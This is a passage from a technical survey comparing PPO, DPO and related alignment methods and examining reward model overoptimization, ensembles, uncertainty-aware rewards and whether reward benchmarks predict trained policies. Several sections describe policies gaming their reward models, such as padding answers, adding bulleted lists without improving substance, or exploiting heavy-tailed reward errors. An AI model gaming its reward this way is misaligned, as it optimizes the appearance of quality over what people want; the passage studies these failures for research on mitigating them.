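The results for PPO depended heavily on tuning. The first version scored 0.706 on the dialogue reward, and three changes, including larger batches, raised this only to 0.718. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming test, the same three changes raised the success rate from 18.0% to 44.4%. The first version had done worse than the untrained starting point, which scored 38.6%. A researcher who looked only at the dialogue reward would have thought the changes hardly mattered.

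Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model both ways on five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO's average was higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. The categories differed much more. This table gives PPO's score minus DPO's:

| Preference data | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of all six categories |
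|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Mean | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

PPO's average advantage in safety depends on one dataset, Chatbot Arena, without which PPO would be 0.2 points behind DPO. A team that needed a coding assistant would have good reason to choose PPO, while one that cared most about truthfulness would usually have done better with DPO. The choice of data mattered more than the choice between the two methods. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

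Ivison and colleagues also found that further PPO training raised scores on AlpacaEval but lowered them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys exact instructions. According to Interconnects, the developers of the Qwen models reported a similar conflict for DPO, which improved human preference evaluations but worsened benchmark results. Someone who counts only outside evidence must therefore still choose between a judge's approval and success at tasks.

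Newer comparisons don't rank the methods consistently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarizes results for Llama-3-8B in which PPO beats DPO by 28.4% to 25.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 74.3% to 73.2% on GSM8K. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, beats PPO on AlpacaEval 2 with 31.5% but trails it slightly on GSM8K with 73.9%. According to the summary, PPO needs four to eight times the training resources of ordinary fine-tuning, while SimPO needs 1.2 times. The summary covers comparisons across several benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence than a single controlled experiment.

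Even the length correction can change how methods rank. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes CPO and tests it against several other methods on AlpacaEval 2. CPO ranks first with or without the correction, but second place changes from DPO to SimPO when the correction is applied. CPO's raw win rate is 0.55 percentage points higher than DPO's, a difference of about four of the 805 prompts.

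### Outside tests after reward training

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both reward and outside results for its method, DPPO, which reached a higher reward than GRPO under a Skywork reward model. The paper also reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DPPO had a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a record for the benchmark's community leaderboard. The win rate is better evidence of good answers than the reward curve. But a leaderboard position also depends on the starting model, so a claim that DPPO beats GRPO needs the same test on a GRPO policy trained from the same model.

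*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes more fully what such training can improve and what it can worsen. The Amazon team put a 106-billion-parameter open model through eight stages of post-training. The last stage used GRPO to optimize the score from an open 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, with a penalty for long answers.

Their main outside test was Arena-Hard v2, in which Claude Sonnet 4 compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. During this stage, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored changed by no more than 1.3 points. The score on Seal-0, a test of web search with conflicting sources, fell from 54.0% to 51.4%.

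Even after its large gain in creative writing, Rufus-Air scored below the 60.3% achieved by GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's version of the same base model. This comparison is useful because a gain can look impressive when the starting point is poor. Rufus-Air scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air on every other benchmark in the report.

The failed trials are at least as informative. When the team trained on all the prompts in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, the model got noticeably worse at coding and instruction following. The team fixed this by removing prompts whose recorded responses were missing or defective. With prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined, so anyone looking only at the reward curve would have judged that run a modest success.

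Arena-Hard wasn't completely separate from training. The team tracked the reward model's score on its prompts every five steps, and if that influenced which checkpoint they released, the final win rates may be slightly too high. The before-and-after figures also measure only what one stage added to one model, not whether GRPO works better than DPO. Chang and colleagues chose not to use DPO because they wanted the reward to act on the policy's own responses.

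## Does a higher proxy reward mean more of what it stands for?

Comparing alignment methods by reward makes sense only if a policy with more proxy reward also has more of the quality that the proxy stands for. Early in training, it usually does. Later, the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality levels off and then falls, which is called overoptimization. Two policies on opposite sides of the peak in quality can have very different rewards and the same quality.

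### A reward model in place of the labelers

Gao and colleagues looked for the peak with a large reward model in place of human labelers. Their 2022 experiment had four steps:

1. They used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the team kept for testing.
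3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both scores as the policy drifted.

The gold model never mislabelled a pair by its own standard, so any disagreement came from what the proxies had failed to learn.

The gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the curves well:

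- Best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how much further drift subtracts from it. Both depend on the proxy. The table uses the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.1. It also assumes that the proxy reward rises by 1.2 for each unit of d, since the team found that the proxy reward grew roughly linearly with d.

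| KL (nats) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 49 | 7 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.0 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at 2.5 when KL is 25 nats and falls back to zero at 100. If method A stops at 9 nats and method B at 49, B has more than twice A's proxy reward but the same gold reward.

These numbers only illustrate the formula. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion responses per prompt to reach 25 nats, but the largest n in the experiment was 60,000, or about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is a stricter test than fitting a curve to results they already had.

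Coefficients from one formula can't be used in the other. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 1.8 when KL is about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148 nats, more than seven times the KL at the peak. The ratio is four for best-of-n, so the reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually. PPO reaches a higher KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so a comparison at low KL favors best-of-n, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak gold reward.

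Policies could reach a higher gold reward when the proxy was larger or was trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't. Policy size mattered less than the team expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL.

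The KL penalty, the usual defence against overoptimization, raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward. Policies trained with it followed the same gold curve as the others but stopped earlier. Adding the penalty would therefore have falsely looked like an improvement on a reward-KL frontier drawn with the proxy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings, which they mostly left at their defaults.

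### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO can still be overoptimized, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same implicit reward margin. They tried seven values of β for each method. Instead of a gold reward, they used the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

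For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Policies with a weak penalty for drift did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest policy started to decline almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly declined.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL. But a parabola in d, which has essentially the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula describes it.

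The cause differs from PPO's, where a reward model keeps scoring new responses and overrates some of them. DPO never scores new responses, and its labels leave the policy's behaviour outside the dataset largely undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the reference model is equally likely to write any of them. One labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy is equally likely to write A and B. The policy could write each of them half the time, or it could almost always write C. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

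The training logs showed no early sign of the decline. Among policies of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no visible relationship between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so longer answers can't be the whole explanation.

### How much more data helps

A proxy trained on more comparisons should be safer to optimize, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for how much safer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. The best achievable gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

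√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the most drift allowed, in nats. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit.

The formula comes from a simple model of selection in which each possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a bell curve. A comparison gives information only about the two responses in it, so 10,000 comparisons cover at most 20,000 responses. The best of 20,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and this grows very slowly with the number of draws. The KL budget has a similar effect because a policy has to drift further to favor rarer responses.

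When data is the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5. The gain is proportional to the square root of log M, so it rises by about 12%. The next tenfold increase in data adds about 10%. These figures don't account for how relevant comparisons on one prompt are to another. If only 1% of the responses in the data were relevant to a given prompt, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would add about 22%.

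To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model as the gold reward. A small Qwen model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of them. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy.

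With error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in this peak (R-squared). When the team added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, the curve still explained 95–96%. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, growth proportional to M would explain only 57% and growth proportional to √M only 80%, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is strong. The evidence for taking the square root of log M is weaker, because plain log M fitted about equally well for that proxy.

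The fitted curves also include a free constant, so they don't confirm that the gain is proportional to √(log M). The 12% figure comes from the theory, not a measurement. The experiment also doesn't support setting the KL budget to log M. Best-of-8,192 drifts by at most 8 nats, so if the prompt-overlap factor didn't matter, that cap would have become the limiting factor at around 3,000 comparisons. But the peak gold reward kept rising as the data grew to 300,000 comparisons.

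The formula also gives a plateau but never a decline. It describes the best anyone could do with the labels, and a bigger budget can't make that worse because the extra budget can go unused. A policy trained against a real proxy can do worse with a bigger budget. Aouad and colleagues did not train policies or use human labels, but they name both as next steps.

### Why optimization selects errors

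A proxy score is the true quality of a response plus an error, so the response with the highest score is probably both good and overrated.

Suppose a proxy score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 responses, chosen by proxy score, scores about 2.5 points above average. Half of that gain, about 1.25 points, is quality, and the rest is error. Choosing by true quality would have gained 1.77 points. In general, the share of the proxy gain that is quality equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances.

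This kind of error makes every gain look larger than it is, but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does, so the ranking of two policies doesn't reverse. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the falls in gold reward in their experiment had another explanation, and they attributed them mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

For example, suppose longer answers are usually better in a dataset whose answers run from 50 to 300 words. If optimization then pushes the policy to pad its answers to 600 words, the proxy reward continues to rise while quality falls. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

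### When the whole gain is error

The shape of the error also matters. An error is heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Formally, the probability that the error exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference model, but are no better than that model in true quality.

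The proof constructs such a policy by making a few extremely overrated responses slightly more common. Suppose the reference model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³. The new policy writes such responses with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model.

| Score threshold t | Share of responses above t, before | Share after | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
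| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.002 |

The gain in reward stays the same while the KL divergence approaches zero. In the last row, 9,999 answers out of 10,000 are no better than before. On a reward-KL frontier, this policy would still rank above almost any policy that doesn't use this trick. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the trick would add 5 nats of KL divergence for a threshold of 10 and 50 nats for a threshold of 100, so the KL penalty would prevent it.

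The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that PPO would find one. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL, and possibly quality too. They think a team is more likely to lose nearly all of the real gain if it caps KL or adjusts the penalty to hit a target KL.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked like a bell curve. One test on random text was ambiguous. A search for text that the larger reward model overrated found nothing dangerous. Writing the best example it found 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so heavy tails remain possible.

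Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality keeps growing as the penalty weakens. The gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so if their proxies also had light-tailed error, that error must have depended on quality.

An example in the paper shows that even a slight dependence between the reward model's errors and quality can stop quality from growing with the score. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but for middling ones, within one standard deviation of the average, it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2. It is right on average at every level of quality. Yet among responses that score above 5, middling ones outnumber excellent ones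 by more than 10,000 to one. As a policy aims for higher scores, the quality of its responses approaches one standard deviation above average, the top of the middling range. The paper gives the limit as average quality, but the best middling responses need the smallest errors to reach a high score, so they come to outnumber the rest.

One remedy for heavy tails is to cap the reward or make it level off, so that no single response can earn an enormous score. This works when enormous scores are mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues point out that if some outcomes really are enormously better or worse than others, as in stock trading, a cap removes the policy's incentive to pursue or avoid them.

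### Stopping early and collecting new labels

The simplest remedy for overoptimization is to stop optimizing before true quality peaks. The proxy reward can't be used to locate that peak because it rises both before and after it. A team therefore needs to check regularly with another measure, such as human comparisons of saved versions of the policy. A KL limit borrowed from another project is a poor substitute because the peak depends on the reward model, the data and the method.

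Instead of stopping early, a team can collect new labels on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into k such rounds would add b × d × log k to the gold reward. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, two rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward at 20 nats from 1.8 to 3.0. The paper doesn't test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

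### Reward model ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If they make different mistakes, their disagreement can expose a response that only one of them overrates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine five scores. In this example, one reward model greatly overrates response A:

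| | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | |
| Mean | 2.6 | 2.0 | A |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 2.0 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | −2.5 | 2.0 | B |

The mean still lets one faulty model decide. The other two rules are conservative and choose B.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and changed 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, or 8.4 nats, taking the mean led to overoptimization, but neither conservative rule did. For one small reward model size, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 75% over the average single reward model. With error-free labels, the gain was about 30%. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed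 a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human preference data. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The smallest ones averaged 65.8% on one summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Training a policy against one of them increased the disagreement. A policy's gain in reward can therefore depend on the random seed of the reward model, and an accuracy test wouldn't reveal it.

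Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles that shared their pretraining, and both worked better than a single reward model. The common check with a held-out reward model is therefore weaker when that model shares its pretraining with the one used for training, because the two tend to overrate the same responses. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and chat assistants overused stock formats. All the reward models in the ensemble scored these habits highly, so disagreement between them could not reveal the error.

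Much of the difference between the two papers probably comes from their data. A consistent bias in human labels teaches all five reward models the same error, which random label changes don't do.

The arbitrary zero point of reward scores also causes a problem for ensembles. If one model adds 100 to its score for every answer about landlords, the lowest score in the ensemble always comes from another model, so the first model has no influence on those answers' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

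### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Several papers from 2026 replace the single score with a range of plausible scores, and then reduce the reward where the range is wide. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for the reduced reward:

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

where the average is over the plausible scores r, and β is the same number that sets the penalty for drift. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. The rule that subtracts a share of the variance is an approximation to the formula. With β at 1, response A in the table gets 1.2, so B still wins. The approximation gave A −2.5, which is lower than any of its five scores. At β = 10, the formula gives A 2.2 and A wins. How cautious the formula is therefore depends on a setting that teams usually choose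 for other reasons.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each score an uncertainty estimate, calibrated with conformal prediction, and uses it to adjust how much each response counts in GRPO's updates. The paper reports less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for evaluating reward models that estimate uncertainty, including how their design and training settings affect the quality of the estimates.

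*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward score from a small number of learned features and treats both the features and their weights as uncertain. On test pairs where the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model. The paper also reports that the gold reward kept up with the proxy reward in best-of-n sampling, whereas using an ordinary reward model led to overoptimization.

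Duan and colleagues included a human check, which is unusual. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a policy trained with the new reward model and one from the starting model. On average, they preferred the trained policy in 51% of pairs and the starting model in 31%, and called the rest ties. But one expert preferred the starting model in 42% of pairs and the other in only 20%. The comparison suggests that training helped, but it doesn't show that the new reward model was the reason, because the experts didn't see answers from a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

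All these methods depend on the reward model being uncertain where it is wrong, but a consistent bias in the labels can make it confident in wrong scores. Conservative ensembles have the best experimental support of the remedies. New labels on the policy's own responses address the problem most directly, provided the labelers don't share the bias.

### The gold reward is also a model

Most of the evidence for these curves and remedies relies on scores from a gold reward model, or from GPT-4 in the DPO experiments. The gold score can be too high if the gold model shares the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues built both models from the same GPT-3 family and warn that similarities between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to people. The gold score can also be too low, because an optimized policy may write good answers that are unlike those the gold model was trained on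 and that it underrates.

The experiments also leave out the difference between what labelers choose and what people want. The rise and fall has appeared with several gold models, methods and datasets, so the pattern is well established. But the KL at the peak in one of these experiments is weak evidence of the KL at which people would start to prefer an earlier version of another policy.

### Testing a particular comparison

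Suppose a paper claims that method A is better than method B because A's policy scores one point higher on the reward model. To test this, the researchers could save several versions of each policy at different levels of drift. People who hadn't labelled the training data would then compare the two policies' answers to new prompts, without knowing which method produced each answer.

People can check the reward model's scores by choosing between the two methods' answers. If A's answers score one point higher than B's on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If they choose A 70% of the time, the real gap is about 0.85 points, so most of the gain is real. If they choose A 55% of the time, the real gap is only 0.2 points, so A is still better but most of its extra reward is error. Below 50%, people prefer B even though A has the higher reward.

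The comparison needs several levels of drift because A may beat B early in training and lose to it later. It should also compare the best version of A with the best version of B, since those are the versions a team would want to release. If the reward gap between A and B widens with further training while people's preference for A shrinks, A's additional reward comes from the reward model's mistakes.

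## Do reward model scores predict the model trained on them?

A reward model's benchmark score predicts fairly well what happens when the model selects among finished responses, but much less well what happens when a policy trains on the rewards it gives. Several groups have tested this by optimizing against a range of reward models and evaluating the results. If benchmark scores reliably predicted how good the trained policy would be, teams could skip much of the expensive work of training policies and asking people to compare them, and readers could put more trust in a gain in reward when the reward model behind it had scored well.

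### Ten reward models with known errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reversing a different share of the labels in each training set. They used each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, for 90 pairings. The researchers measured each proxy's accuracy against the gold model on RewardBench's responses, then optimized against every reward model using best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty.

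Wen and colleagues measure success as a ratio. If a policy trained on the gold model gains 2 points of gold reward and one trained on the proxy gains 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. More accurate proxies usually had higher ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But they call the link weak, because proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

The correlation also depended on which responses were used to test accuracy. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n when the test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one, and for PPO when they compared an excellent response with a middling one. PPO optimizes the policy harder, so the reward model has to distinguish good responses from better ones. Testing accuracy on responses from the policy's starting model changed the correlation little for PPO (0.65 instead of 0.61) and lowered it to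 0.64 for best-of-n.

Reward model accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to others. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two made the test slightly more predictive. Calibration, or how closely a reward model's predicted probabilities match actual preferences, had almost no relation to the results.

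The paper also derives how accuracy should relate to overoptimization if quality and error follow independent bell curves, as in the previous section's example. Under its formula, half of any gain in proxy reward is real at 75% accuracy, and about 90% is real at 90% accuracy. The best-of-n results included outliers that don't fit this formula. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as drift increased, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

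These reward models differed only in random label errors, so the experiment can't show how well accuracy predicts results when reward models have different systematic faults, such as overrating long answers.

### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used human voters to test nine popular reward models that had scored well on the original RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team built preference pairs by taking its highest-scored response as the preferred one and a response from a random place in its ranking as the rejected one. They then trained one policy with DPO on each set of pairs, so the nine policies differed only in which reward model had labelled their data.

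Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these policies and three unmodified Llama models over six days in September 2024. Their 12,190 votes produced the ratings below, each with a margin of about 10 points either way. The middle column shows each reward model's accuracy on answers that a program can check.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Rating of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
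| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *None (the policy before DPO)* | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 1172 |

The best policy would win about 55% of votes against the starting model, and four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, ranked last.

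Accuracy on individual human votes predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Replacing each reward model's average score across categories with a score near its lowest raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakest area during training. How well a reward model ranked the benchmark's 20 chatbots had almost no relation to the ratings. That ranking averages over many comparisons, so a reward model can get it right while misjudging many of the individual pairs that DPO learns from.

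Among these nine, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, so a higher score tended to go with a worse policy. This shows that a lead near the top of that leaderboard was no reason to expect a better policy. The benchmark may still be useful for spotting broken reward models, since the experiment didn't include any.

Accuracy on human votes had a built-in advantage as a predictor, because most of the training prompts, the benchmark's votes and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. When the researchers adjusted the final votes for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on checkable answers didn't change. Some of the benchmark's designers also built the two Athene reward models. The voters couldn't have knowingly favored these models, but the designers may have had the same kind of vote in mind for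 both projects.

### Selecting responses and training on scores

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results from both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, each of 113 reward models chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not on preferences. The RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result over seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual recall. The researchers used this fairly weak model because stronger models got more of their 16 responses right, which left the reward models less to choose between.

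They then used PPO to train the same model with 17 of the reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The untrained policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3. These five reward models show the range of outcomes:

| Starting point of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
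| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine reward models started from a Tulu model and were trained on data that included Tulu's. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the higher-scoring reward models did not produce better policies. The policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Two of the nine reward models had the same starting point, data and settings, yet their policies differed by 0.8 points, so most of the 1.2-point spread among the policies could be chance.

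The results may be flat partly because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, which hides any later decline. The starting model and the training prompts may also have limited how far any policy could improve, whatever the reward model.

Best-of-16 uses the reward model to choose among 16 responses from a fixed policy, whereas PPO repeatedly updates the policy using the reward model's scores. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one response in 1,000. With best-of-16, such a response appears for about 1.6% of prompts. A PPO run that samples 100,000 responses will contain about 100 of them, and each high score makes similar responses more likely.

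Random errors may hurt best-of-16 selection more than training. A single wrong score can decide which of 16 responses a user gets, while random errors partly cancel out over thousands of training updates. This could explain why the reward model that scored 49.8 gave the worst best-of-16 result of the nine but trained a policy as good as the others. PPO's results also depend on the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure.

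Best-of-n takes much less compute than PPO, which makes it a convenient way to validate a benchmark. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked a benchmark for counselling dialogues against best-of-n and found a positive correlation. This supports using the benchmark to choose a reward model for selection, but it is little evidence that the benchmark can identify a good reward model for training.

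### Reward models from a different lineage

The Llama-based reward model in the last row of the table has the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 17, yet the policy trained with it barely improved on its starting point. This reward model was trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data as the one in the first row, but it started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tulu. That change raised the benchmark score by 5 points and the best-of-16 result by 2.6, but lowered the PPO result by 5.9.

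Both starting points come from the same Llama base model, so they differ only in their later training. The other two Llama-based reward models also produced weak policies, which scored 55.8 and 56.4. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't eliminate the gap. A mismatch in prompts lowered scores less. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run, produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

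Malik and colleagues advise teams to train a reward model from their own starting model, using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of downloading that one. The advice is sensible for a setup like theirs, but the evidence for it comes from one policy and three reward models of a different lineage. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, InternLM2-7B came from a different family than the policy and still produced the third-best result, while a Llama-based Skywork model produced no improvement. That experiment used DPO, which uses the reward model only to label data. But Amazon's Rufus-Air team used reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model on a policy from the GLM family, and its win rates rose. A different lineage is therefore a warning sign but doesn't reliably predict failure.

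### Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before they choose the better response. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two such judges, a general model called Qwen3-14B and a specialized one called RRM-32B:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences | 74.1% | 74.7% |
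| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 with the wrong reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |

The first three rows give no reason to prefer either judge. The researchers also used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on outside tests.

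The last row suggests why. In one of the paper's examples, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but it does so because that reply has a bulleted list. A policy trained with that judge could earn reward by adding lists without becoming more sympathetic.

To detect correct verdicts backed by wrong reasoning, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference and check whether the judge's reasoning matched it. Gemini's decisions agreed closely with those of human annotators in a small test of 53 cases. The fidelity score is the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasoning are right. On HelpSteer3, the average outside score of the trained policies had a correlation of 0.37 with label accuracy and 0.95 with the fidelity score.

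That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The analysis appears to cover seven judges, and without RRM-32B the published scores give a correlation of 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. The collapse is good evidence that accuracy can miss a serious fault, but there is only weak evidence that fidelity is generally a much better predictor.

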